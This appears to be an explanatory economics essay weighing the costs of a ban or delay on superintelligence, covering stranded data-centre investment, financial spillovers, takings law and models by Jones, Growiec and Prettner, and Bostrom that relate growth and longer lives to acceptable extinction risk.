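Many workers might not gain from faster growth. In the survey's scenario of rapid AI progress, the economists expected about 10 million fewer American jobs by 2050 because of AI, with the richest tenth of households holding 80% of the country's wealth. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a transition to AGI in which wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Korinek's scenarios also include growth of 18% a year, so total output can grow quickly while wages fall. Unless governments redistributed the gains, someone who lived on wages and owned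 no shares could be better off with a year's delay.

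## What would a halt do to the money already invested in AI?

Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, and they have promised to spend trillions more. A ban could turn part of this into stranded investment, meaning assets and commitments that lose their value because a rule forbids their intended use. The losses could then spread to lenders, savers and workers who have nothing to do with AI. This cost would begin as soon as a ban passed, even if superintelligence turned out to be decades away or useless.

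### How much money is exposed

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in late October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, and that the company expects total sales of about $130 billion next quarter.

A few cloud companies do much of the buying. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 and look likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

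They have also signed contracts for years ahead. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, puts the future commitments of those four and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Meta's share is over $800 billion, a little under half of it for data-centre leases that have not started yet and run for up to 30 years.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is around 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and six times its available cash and credit. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

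Adding all these figures together would count some commitments twice. If an AI developer promises to rent chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to buy them from Nvidia, the same chips appear in both sets of commitments. Suppliers also invest in their own customers, so some of the money comes back to them as sales. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, in which companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If the customer in such a deal gets into trouble, the supplier loses sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

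More of the money is now borrowed. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects investment in American data centres to total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railways or the telecoms boom took. Because this is more than the cloud companies earn, they increasingly lease data centres from separate companies that borrow to build them. Those companies already owe about $1.4 trillion, roughly half of it to banks, according to 许's article about an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

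The largest exposure is in the stock market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those figures imply that the seven now make up about a quarter of the market.

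### What each kind of ban would strand

If a law stops only the training of more powerful models, companies can keep selling their existing models and use the training chips to serve customers instead. The cost to the owners depends partly on how many chips have to switch. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on running models for customers. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a rule covering only the largest runs would force fewer chips to switch. These figures are two years old and cover one company, and the share of computing used to serve customers has probably grown since.

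Customers might take up much of the spare capacity. Nolan, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that computing power on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on long ones. This price difference suggests that chips are scarce. But if a large share of the world's AI chips switched at once to serving customers, the price of renting them would fall.

A single data centre shows how much the type of ban matters. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion: $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, and $13 billion for the buildings and power supply. According to Fitzgerald, Google has told investors that its servers generally last six years and its data centres seven to 40. If a campus is two years old, and its equipment loses value evenly over six years and its buildings and power supply over 20 years, it is worth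 about $30 billion: $18.7 billion for the equipment and $11.7 billion for the buildings and power supply.

| Loss to the owner | Only frontier training stops | Three-quarters of the chips must shut down | The government takes every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $5 billion | $14 billion | $19 billion |
| Buildings and power supply | none | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| **Total** | **$5 billion** | **$18 billion** | **$25 billion** |
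| Share of the campus's value | 15% | 61% | 81% |

The figure for a training ban assumes that half the equipment was used to train models and now earns half as much. The other two figures assume that the owner gets nothing for the chips but can sell the empty space and its power connection for half their former value.

The results depend a lot on the inputs. With OpenAI's 2024 split between training and customers, the loss from a training ban rises to about $7 billion. If chips last three years rather than six, a two-year-old campus has less value left to lose, and the three totals fall to about $2 billion, $11 billion and $15 billion. But chips lose value largely because better ones come out, so a ban that discouraged the development of new chips could keep the old ones useful for longer.

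The five biggest spenders will have put about $1.2 trillion into capital projects in 2025 and 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Some of this has nothing to do with AI, and some has already lost value. If about $1 trillion is left, the percentages in the table give national losses of very roughly $150 billion, $600 billion and $800 billion.

As written, most of the proposed bans are closest to the first column. The Statement on Superintelligence and the British bill don't mention existing chatbots. The American bill could go further if a court decided that a model already on sale met its broad definition of superintelligence. Under Scher and colleagues' limit on training, chips could still run old models. The cost of the draft treaty would depend on what its international supervisors allowed. A government that doubted its ability to detect secret training might prefer to shut chips down,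 which costs several times as much.

### How the shock would spread

Even a ban that left every existing chip running would hurt chipmakers badly, because their sales depend on expansion. Suppose that half of the AI chips now in use are less than a year old, and that each lasts six years. If their owners only replaced old chips, they would buy on average a sixth of the stock each year instead of half. Orders would fall by two-thirds, taking Nvidia's data-centre sales from about $108 billion a quarter to $36 billion. The fall would be steeper at first, since few chips would be old enough to replace.

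Much of that lost production would be outside the United States. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra American spending on data centres goes on imports, mostly computers and communications equipment. The construction work is nearly all domestic, so American builders and electricians would lose jobs quickly, and Asian manufacturers would bear much of the loss in chip orders.

Who pays for unwanted computing capacity would depend on the contracts. In American law, a party can usually escape a contract if a new rule makes it illegal to carry out. If a ban only made rented chips less useful, renting them would still be legal, and the customer would probably still owe the money. AI developers could then face bills for computing power they had meant to use for training. If they went bankrupt, the cloud companies and data-centre owners would bear the loss.

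A halt might also hurt the lenders who finance data centres. Meta's Hyperion data centre belongs to a separate company that borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. With so little equity, a 10% fall in a project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake, and a bigger fall would start to hurt the lenders, as 许 reports. Meta can leave at the end of any four-year lease term, but it would then have to honour its guarantee of the building's remaining value, so its shareholders would bear some of the losses before the lenders did. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say that these debts endanger the financial system. He is more worried that outsiders can't see who would bear the losses.

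A halt would hurt households mainly by lowering share prices, which would make people feel poorer and spend less. Furman has estimated the size of this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. In his simulation, data-centre construction alone has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment comes from abroad. Adding the stock-market boom raises that to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Ending both booms would roughly reverse these effects in the model, lowering growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point in the year after. He calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but stresses that it is only one model.

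Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated a much worse outcome in an article for *The Economist* in October 2025. She estimated that a crash as large as the dotcom crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. It could cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two, before counting any fall in investment.

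The two estimates differ mostly because they describe different crashes. Furman assumes that AI stocks lose their gains and the Federal Reserve responds by cutting interest rates. Gopinath assumes a fall across the whole market as bad as the worst in recent memory for technology shares. Other evidence doesn't clearly favour either estimate. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1% in early 2026, so a sudden stop would be noticeable. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* says in its headline that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centres.

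The Bank of England said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had risen, and that shares of AI-focused technology companies looked particularly expensive. A year later, Vamvakidis and Wu listed an AI-driven correction among the three main risks to financial markets. They note that high public debt and renewed inflation leave governments and central banks much less room than before to respond to a shock. In the IMF's latest stress test, which models a general downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require.

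None of these institutions estimated the effect of a ban. In an ordinary crash, investors lose faith in AI because customers won't pay enough for it. After a ban on frontier training, the customers would still be there and the companies could stop spending on the next model, so some might become more profitable for a while. But a permanent ban would remove the hope of a recovery, which might make share prices fall further. It is hard to know which effect would be larger. Gopinath's figures are a reasonable guide to a bad case, and Furman's to a mild one.

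### Real losses, transfers and what a halt would free

Many of the companies' losses would be transfers. If a cloud company cancels a $100 order for chips, Nvidia loses $100 of sales but the cloud company keeps the $100. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Xinhua, so the chips would have cost about $25 to make. The other $75 is profit that Nvidia's shareholders lose and the cloud company's shareholders keep. The $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend is likewise a poor measure of what a ban would destroy, because most of it is still unspent.

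Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect from AI, and some of those profits would come from the later growth that a delay gives up. Adding a $20 trillion fall in the stock market to an estimate of lost growth therefore counts some of the same loss twice.

The real losses are chips that sit idle, half-finished buildings, workers who spend months unemployed, and sound businesses that fail because their banks have stopped lending. If a ban also shut down existing models, their users would lose tools they rely on. This would inconvenience many people, but it probably wouldn't reduce output much yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far.

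But a halt would also free resources that the AI boom has made scarce. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have risen for things data centres need, such as memory chips, which phones and computers also use. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus uses as much as 850,000 households do.

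Other kinds of construction could also recover. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres squeezed it out. Furman reports that spending on non-residential building other than data centres and power fell by 13% over a year, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Not all of that is due to AI, but the boom has pushed up interest rates, which makes other projects more expensive. Furman guessed that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of the growth that AI contributed (Fortune, 2025).

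A halt would cause losses before the resources used for AI could be put to other uses. Builders can move from data centres to houses within months if someone will pay for the houses. Memory factories need time to change what they make, and the most advanced AI chips are of little use in a phone. A halt would do less harm in a booming economy with high interest rates than in a slump, when there is little other demand for the workers or the electricity.

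### Is the disruption a reason not to ban AI?

Money already spent is no reason to continue AI development. If a company has put $41 billion into a campus, that money is gone whether or not a ban passes. Legislators should compare what the campus could still produce with the danger of letting it be used to train more models. The amount spent matters only as an indication of how much disruption a ban would cause.

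The disruption would be costly, but it looks small next to the other quantities in this debate. If a ban caused something like Gopinath's crash, and American output stayed 2% lower for three years, the loss would be about $2 trillion. At the value Clancy uses for a year of life, that is about as bad as a 0.05% chance that all Americans die. Furman's milder version, with output about 0.5% lower in the first year and 0.75% lower in the second, would cost roughly $420 billion, equivalent to a chance of about 0.01%. Someone who thinks a ban would lower the risk of extinction by even one percentage point should accept either recession.

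This comparison values a recession only by lost output, although unemployment hurts people in ways that GDP doesn't show, and it ignores losses in other countries. It also leaves out the possibility that a deep enough crisis could turn voters against the ban. But these omissions would have to be enormous to reverse the result for anyone who takes a risk of several per cent seriously. Stranded investment is a stronger objection to a ban that would reduce the risk very little, such as one that rival countries ignored.

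Part of the loss might also happen without a ban. If AI shares are overpriced and would crash within a few years anyway, a ban would bring the crash forward but wouldn't be to blame for all of it. Investors who saw a ban coming would also cut back before it passed, so it would strand less investment.

While the boom lasts, however, waiting makes a halt more expensive. Capital spending by the five largest companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. If his forecast of $10.3 trillion by 2032 is right, a ban in the early 2030s would affect several times as much equipment and debt as one now. It would also face more opposition, because more pension funds and banks would depend on AI. Anyone who thinks a ban will eventually be necessary therefore has a reason to want it early. Someone who thinks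 a ban will probably prove unnecessary can reply that even the smaller loss from an early ban may well be needless.

### Phasing, notice and compensation

Governments could reduce the damage by giving owners time to use up what they have bought. The campus that would lose $18 billion if it had to shut down three-quarters of its chips at once would lose about $7 billion if it had three years' notice and bought nothing new in the meantime. Its equipment would then have only a year of useful life left when the rule took effect.

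Advance notice is much riskier for the training itself. If developers knew that frontier training would become illegal in three years, they would have a strong incentive to train the most powerful models they could before the deadline. It makes more sense to stop the training immediately and phase in any limits on hardware. Stopping the training is also the cheap part, at $5 billion of the campus's $30 billion in the example. But chips left in service could be used for secret training, so the phase-in only works with good monitoring.

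Whether the government must compensate owners depends on what it does to their property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that the government required growers to hand over, so the rule would probably apply to confiscated chips too.

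Owners would have a weaker case against a rule that only restricted how they used their chips. Courts usually decide such "regulatory takings" claims under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), considering how much money the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. A ban on frontier training that left most of a data centre's value intact would probably survive. The government could also cite older cases about dangerous uses of property, such as *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which the Court let Kansas ban making alcohol without compensating a brewer whose brewery became nearly worthless.

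A government that bans an industry it had encouraged may have to compensate it, as Germany did when it phased out nuclear power. Parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors in late 2010, then ordered an accelerated closure in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the closure in 2016 but said power companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, including investments they had made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. By the same logic, AI companies could make a stronger claim if their governments had encouraged them to build. A legislature considering a ban could limit later claims by announcing now that it would not compensate anyone for chips ordered after a certain date.

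Compensation would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers, and companies that expect a payout have less reason to be careful about what they build. But it could keep a bank or a supplier from failing, and it might reduce opposition to a ban. Paying owners the depreciated cost of their equipment would be far cheaper than covering the fall in their share prices. If a ban shut down three-quarters of the chips, paying in full for the roughly $600 billion of stranded equipment and buildings would cost a little under 2% of one year's American GDP.

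## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Weighing lost growth against extinction requires a common scale for income and survival. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the model of weak links, uses utility, economists' measure of how good a life is for the person living it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he imagines a planner who decides for everyone and wants the highest total utility, allowing for the chance that everyone dies.

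### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, the planner can switch on an advanced AI and choose how many years to run it. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. Once the planner switches it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the same level forever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones makes all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the planner is choosing how big a gamble to take.

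Another year of running the AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of death. Jones uses American figures that value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner switches the AI on. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth a larger multiple of their consumption. The planner stops when the multiple reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

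How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. People then have to become about 55 times richer before the planner stops, which takes 40 years:

- Rise in consumption: e<sup>0.10 × 40</sup> = e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55
- Chance of survival: e<sup>−0.01 × 40</sup> = e<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 0.67

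The planner therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. (These formulas compound continuously. Compounding once a year gives a 45-fold rise and the same chance of survival.)

A slightly higher risk, above about 1.7% a year, reverses the decision. At 2%, the loss from the first year of running the AI would equal 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%, so the planner would never switch it on. Jones says his 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up", so neither answer is a recommendation.

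The model also assumes no growth while the AI is off, which overstates the AI's benefit. Tom Houlden's blog post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), named after Jones's paper, instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

### Why the value of extra income matters so much

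Economists use a curvature parameter, γ (gamma), to describe how strongly marginal utility diminishes. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*c*<sup>γ</sup>, where *c* is consumption. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

The table shows how this affects the utility of a year of life. Today's level is 6 in every column, to match the American value of a year of life.

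| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Four times as much | 7.39 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, compared with 6 at today's income, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Someone choosing between today's income forever and a gamble on infinite income would refuse the gamble if the chance of death were above one in seven, or about 14%.

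The planner in the first model becomes much more cautious too. With a 1% yearly risk and a γ of 2, the best choice is to run the AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. With a γ of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%. When Houlden added ordinary growth, planners with γ this high never switched the AI on.

Jones finds the low values of γ hard to accept, because a planner with a γ of 1 or less would take any risk short of certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner also prefer values above 1, which they say most studies of individual behaviour support, and treat 1.5 as realistic. But those studies look at ordinary decisions about money, and it is unclear whether they are much help in deciding what risks humanity should take with its own survival.

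### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the planner can't switch the AI off. Launching it either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The planner discounts future utility by 1% a year (after allowing for births), and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones then considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

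The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still launch. The "longer lives only" column follows from Jones's formula if growth stays at 2%, though he did not report it.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Longer lives only | Longer lives and 10% growth | Longer lives and infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 28% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
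| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. This is half the 14% from the simpler gamble, because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

Longer lives justify about the same risk whatever the curvature of the utility function. Jones explains that this is because the lives gained and the lives risked are "in the same units". With 1% discounting and a 1% death rate, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 more years (1 ÷ 0.02). If the death rate halves, that rises to about 67 (1 ÷ 0.015). A 25% chance of extinction brings the 67 back down to 50, so the planner breaks even at about that risk without considering income. Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from the same kind of arithmetic, without discounting.

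Halving the death rate is a large assumption, but smaller cuts would also justify some risk. With a γ of 2 and no extra growth, cutting death rates by a tenth would justify a risk of about 5%, the same as permanent 10% growth would. The low, middle and high estimates of lives lost to a delay assume that new treatments would prevent about 7.5%, 30% and 81% of deaths. If death rates fell by those amounts as soon as the AI launched, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula would be roughly 4%, 16% and 42%.

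So for people with average American incomes, the case for moving fast rests mainly on longer lives. Someone who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich but doubts it would do much for medicine should accept only a small chance of extinction, unless they think utility is close to logarithmic.

### How well do the low cut-offs hold up?

Growiec and Prettner reach even lower figures for growth alone. With 3% discounting, 30% annual growth and a γ of 1.5, their planner would launch only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. That limit falls to about one in 87,000 with a γ of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

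The paper also covers an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay. With a γ of 1.5, the planner would still launch it if extinction came at least 196 years later. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the total value of the future, so this result is nearly the same as refusing a 0.3% risk, though it sounds much more reckless. Anyone who finds it outrageous to accept certain extinction in two centuries has a reason to distrust the discount rate.

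Growiec and Prettner's cut-offs are very low largely because of how they measure the value of being alive. They set utility to zero at the consumption people need to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. Utility is then already close to its maximum, so further growth adds little. At a γ of 1.5, these assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If the same calculation used six, the cut-off would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. The higher figure is easier to defend because it is based on estimates of how much people will give up to lower their risk of dying.

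Their planner also gains nothing except income, so these results don't conflict with what Jones found about longer lives.

Jones's figures are for an average American, which may be the biggest problem with applying them to the world. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he points out that people in poor countries might accept more risk because extra money is worth more to them. For someone who consumes half the American average, his formula with a γ of 2 raises the acceptable risk for 10% growth from about 5% to 10%. Most people in the world consume less than that. But the formula gives life no value for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. This is plainly wrong, so the model can't show how much risk growth would justify for the very poor.

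The ceiling on utility is also open to question, because new goods could raise it. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility levels off as people get more horses, and might conclude that wealth can't improve life beyond a certain point. They would be wrong, because later generations invented other goods that people wanted. Superintelligence might also create goods that no amount of money can buy today. If these doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 would rise from 7% to 54%. No one knows how far new goods could raise the ceiling, so an opponent of delay can reasonably argue that Jones undervalues growth. But that argument depends on the invention of extraordinary new goods, since more of what people already buy would not be enough.

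### How much is it worth paying to lower the risk?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend to make it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid-19.

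US agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Charles Jones's main example, AI brings a one-time 1% chance of extinction within ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

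Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. On average, the best level of spending on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, and in most of the others it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). These estimates count only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future.

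A ban also gives up income for safety, so the same prices can help judge it. At $100,000 per person, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. If superintelligence raised world growth from 3% to 10%, a one-year delay would cost the world $143 trillion over ten years. The United States would lose about $35 trillion of that if its losses were proportional to its output. The delay would therefore have to lower the risk by about one percentage point to be worth ten years of lost income to Americans. The losses would continue after that, but they would count for less because people would already be much richer and income has diminishing marginal utility.

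This test is harder for a ban to pass than it may seem. One year of extra research would have to remove a tenth of the total risk if that risk is 10%, and all of it if the risk is 1%.

### What the planner ignores

Jones's utilitarian planner adds up everyone's expected utility. If the total is high enough, the planner will take a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, even if most people would refuse the gamble. The planner also doesn't care who gets the extra income. If most of it went to people who were already rich, growth would justify less risk than the tables suggest.

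The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower his cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner defend that view in a companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). Births can replace people who die one at a time, but nobody is left to have children after an extinction. This matters only to someone who cares whether humanity continues. (Counting future generations more heavily can move Jones's cut-offs in either direction, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives.)

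The growth rates, the death rates and the yearly risk are all assumptions, not estimates based on evidence about superintelligence. Jones also assumes that there is no extinction risk if the planner never launches. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises this assumption because existing technologies may already be dangerous and further progress could make them safer.

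For a debate about bans, however, the most important omission is the option to wait. The second model includes only two choices, launching now or never, so its cut-offs apply to a permanent ban. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk as far as it can, and only then compare the remaining risk with the cut-off.

Houlden tried a simple version of this by adding a six-month pause to the first model. The AI brought 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, which the pause lowered to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger safety gain. It seems odd that a pause should appeal less to the more cautious planners. The likely reason is that they would run the AI for only a few years, so they have little total risk to reduce. This depends on being able to switch the AI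 off, which is exactly what Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could do with a superintelligence. (Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found an error in the code, so those results are best ignored.)

If nobody can switch an AI off once it is launched, a planner who would accept a 29% risk of extinction today might still do better to wait. If a year of research would lower the risk to 20%, launching now would add nine percentage points to the risk just to get the benefits a year sooner. Bostrom's timing models address this choice.

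## If launching gets safer with time, how long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery that a patient can have now or later. Surgeons may learn to do the operation more safely, so she might be less likely to die on the table next year than today, but her heart could fail before then. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom prefers the surgery comparison because a patient who refuses surgery, unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, is still in danger from her heart disease.

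Bostrom uses the comparison to set up a calculation. He asks how many more years people now alive could expect to live, on average, if superintelligence launched at different times. To keep this manageable, he treats the launch as a single event that either kills everyone at once or sharply lowers death rates. (The patient risks only her own life, while a launch would also risk the lives of people who object to it, but the calculation leaves that aside.)

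### Launching now or never

The simplest version is a now-or-never choice between living 40 more years and gambling on 1,400. The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years is how long someone would live on average if their yearly risk of death stayed at 0.07% forever (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

If *x* is the probability of catastrophe, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This equals 40 years when *x* is about 97%, which is the cut-off.

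That cut-off depends heavily on medicine being able to stop ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the cut-off falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure particular diseases but not ageing should use a cut-off closer to 33%, which is still higher than most estimates of the risk.

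Bostrom notes that a failed launch might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of failure. Some readers of his post countered that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. The model leaves out both possibilities.

### How the timing model works

The now-or-never model can't show whether a launch in five years would be better than one today. For that, Bostrom needs to know how quickly people die during the delay and how quickly research makes the launch safer. His timing model has four inputs:

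- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the hazard rate before the launch, meaning each person's chance of dying per year. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard rate after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research lowers the catastrophe probability by 10% a year, from 20% to 18% to 16.2% and so on, then *r* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

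Suppose the catastrophe probability has fallen to *p*, and people are deciding whether to wait another year. Another year of research would lower the probability by about *r* × *p*. But a share *m*<sub>0</sub> of people would die during the wait, and a share 1 − *p* of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*). Waiting also gives people another ordinary year of life. Compared with the 1,400 years they hope to gain, that year is worth 1/1,400, or *m*<sub>1</sub>.

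The best time to launch is when the gains from waiting have fallen to the level of the cost:

*r* × *p* + *m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the catastrophe probability at which people should stop waiting:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

The best wait, *t*∗, is the time it takes for research to bring the probability down from *p*<sub>0</sub> to that level:

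*t*∗ = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

People should wait until another year of research would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths during that year. If the formula gives zero or a negative number, the risk is already low enough that they should launch immediately.

Take a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. In the first year, research lowers the risk by two percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the cost is also about two points. The gain is only slightly larger than the cost, and the formula gives a wait of eight months:

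*t*∗ = (1/0.105) × ln[0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243] ≈ 0.67 years

If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research removes five percentage points. Deaths during that year offset only about 1.25 points of that gain, because half of the people who die would have been killed by the launch anyway. Waiting is clearly worthwhile, and the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases people launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. The starting risk changes only how long that takes.

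The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of progress, calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 97% |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 17 years | 93% |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
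| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

One entry differs from Bostrom's published table, which gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same as for an 80% risk. The formula gives 31.4 years, as a reader pointed out in the comments on his post, so the published figure is probably a typo.

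It is worth waiting longest when the risk is high and safety progress is slow. If progress is very fast, a year or two is enough to make the launch fairly safe. If there is no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so people should never launch if the risk is above 97% and otherwise launch now.

Another reader worried that a government would keep postponing the launch because it would find the same reasons to wait each time it ran the model. This wouldn't happen as long as research kept making progress, because the risk would fall closer to the 19% target each year, and rerunning the model wouldn't change the target.

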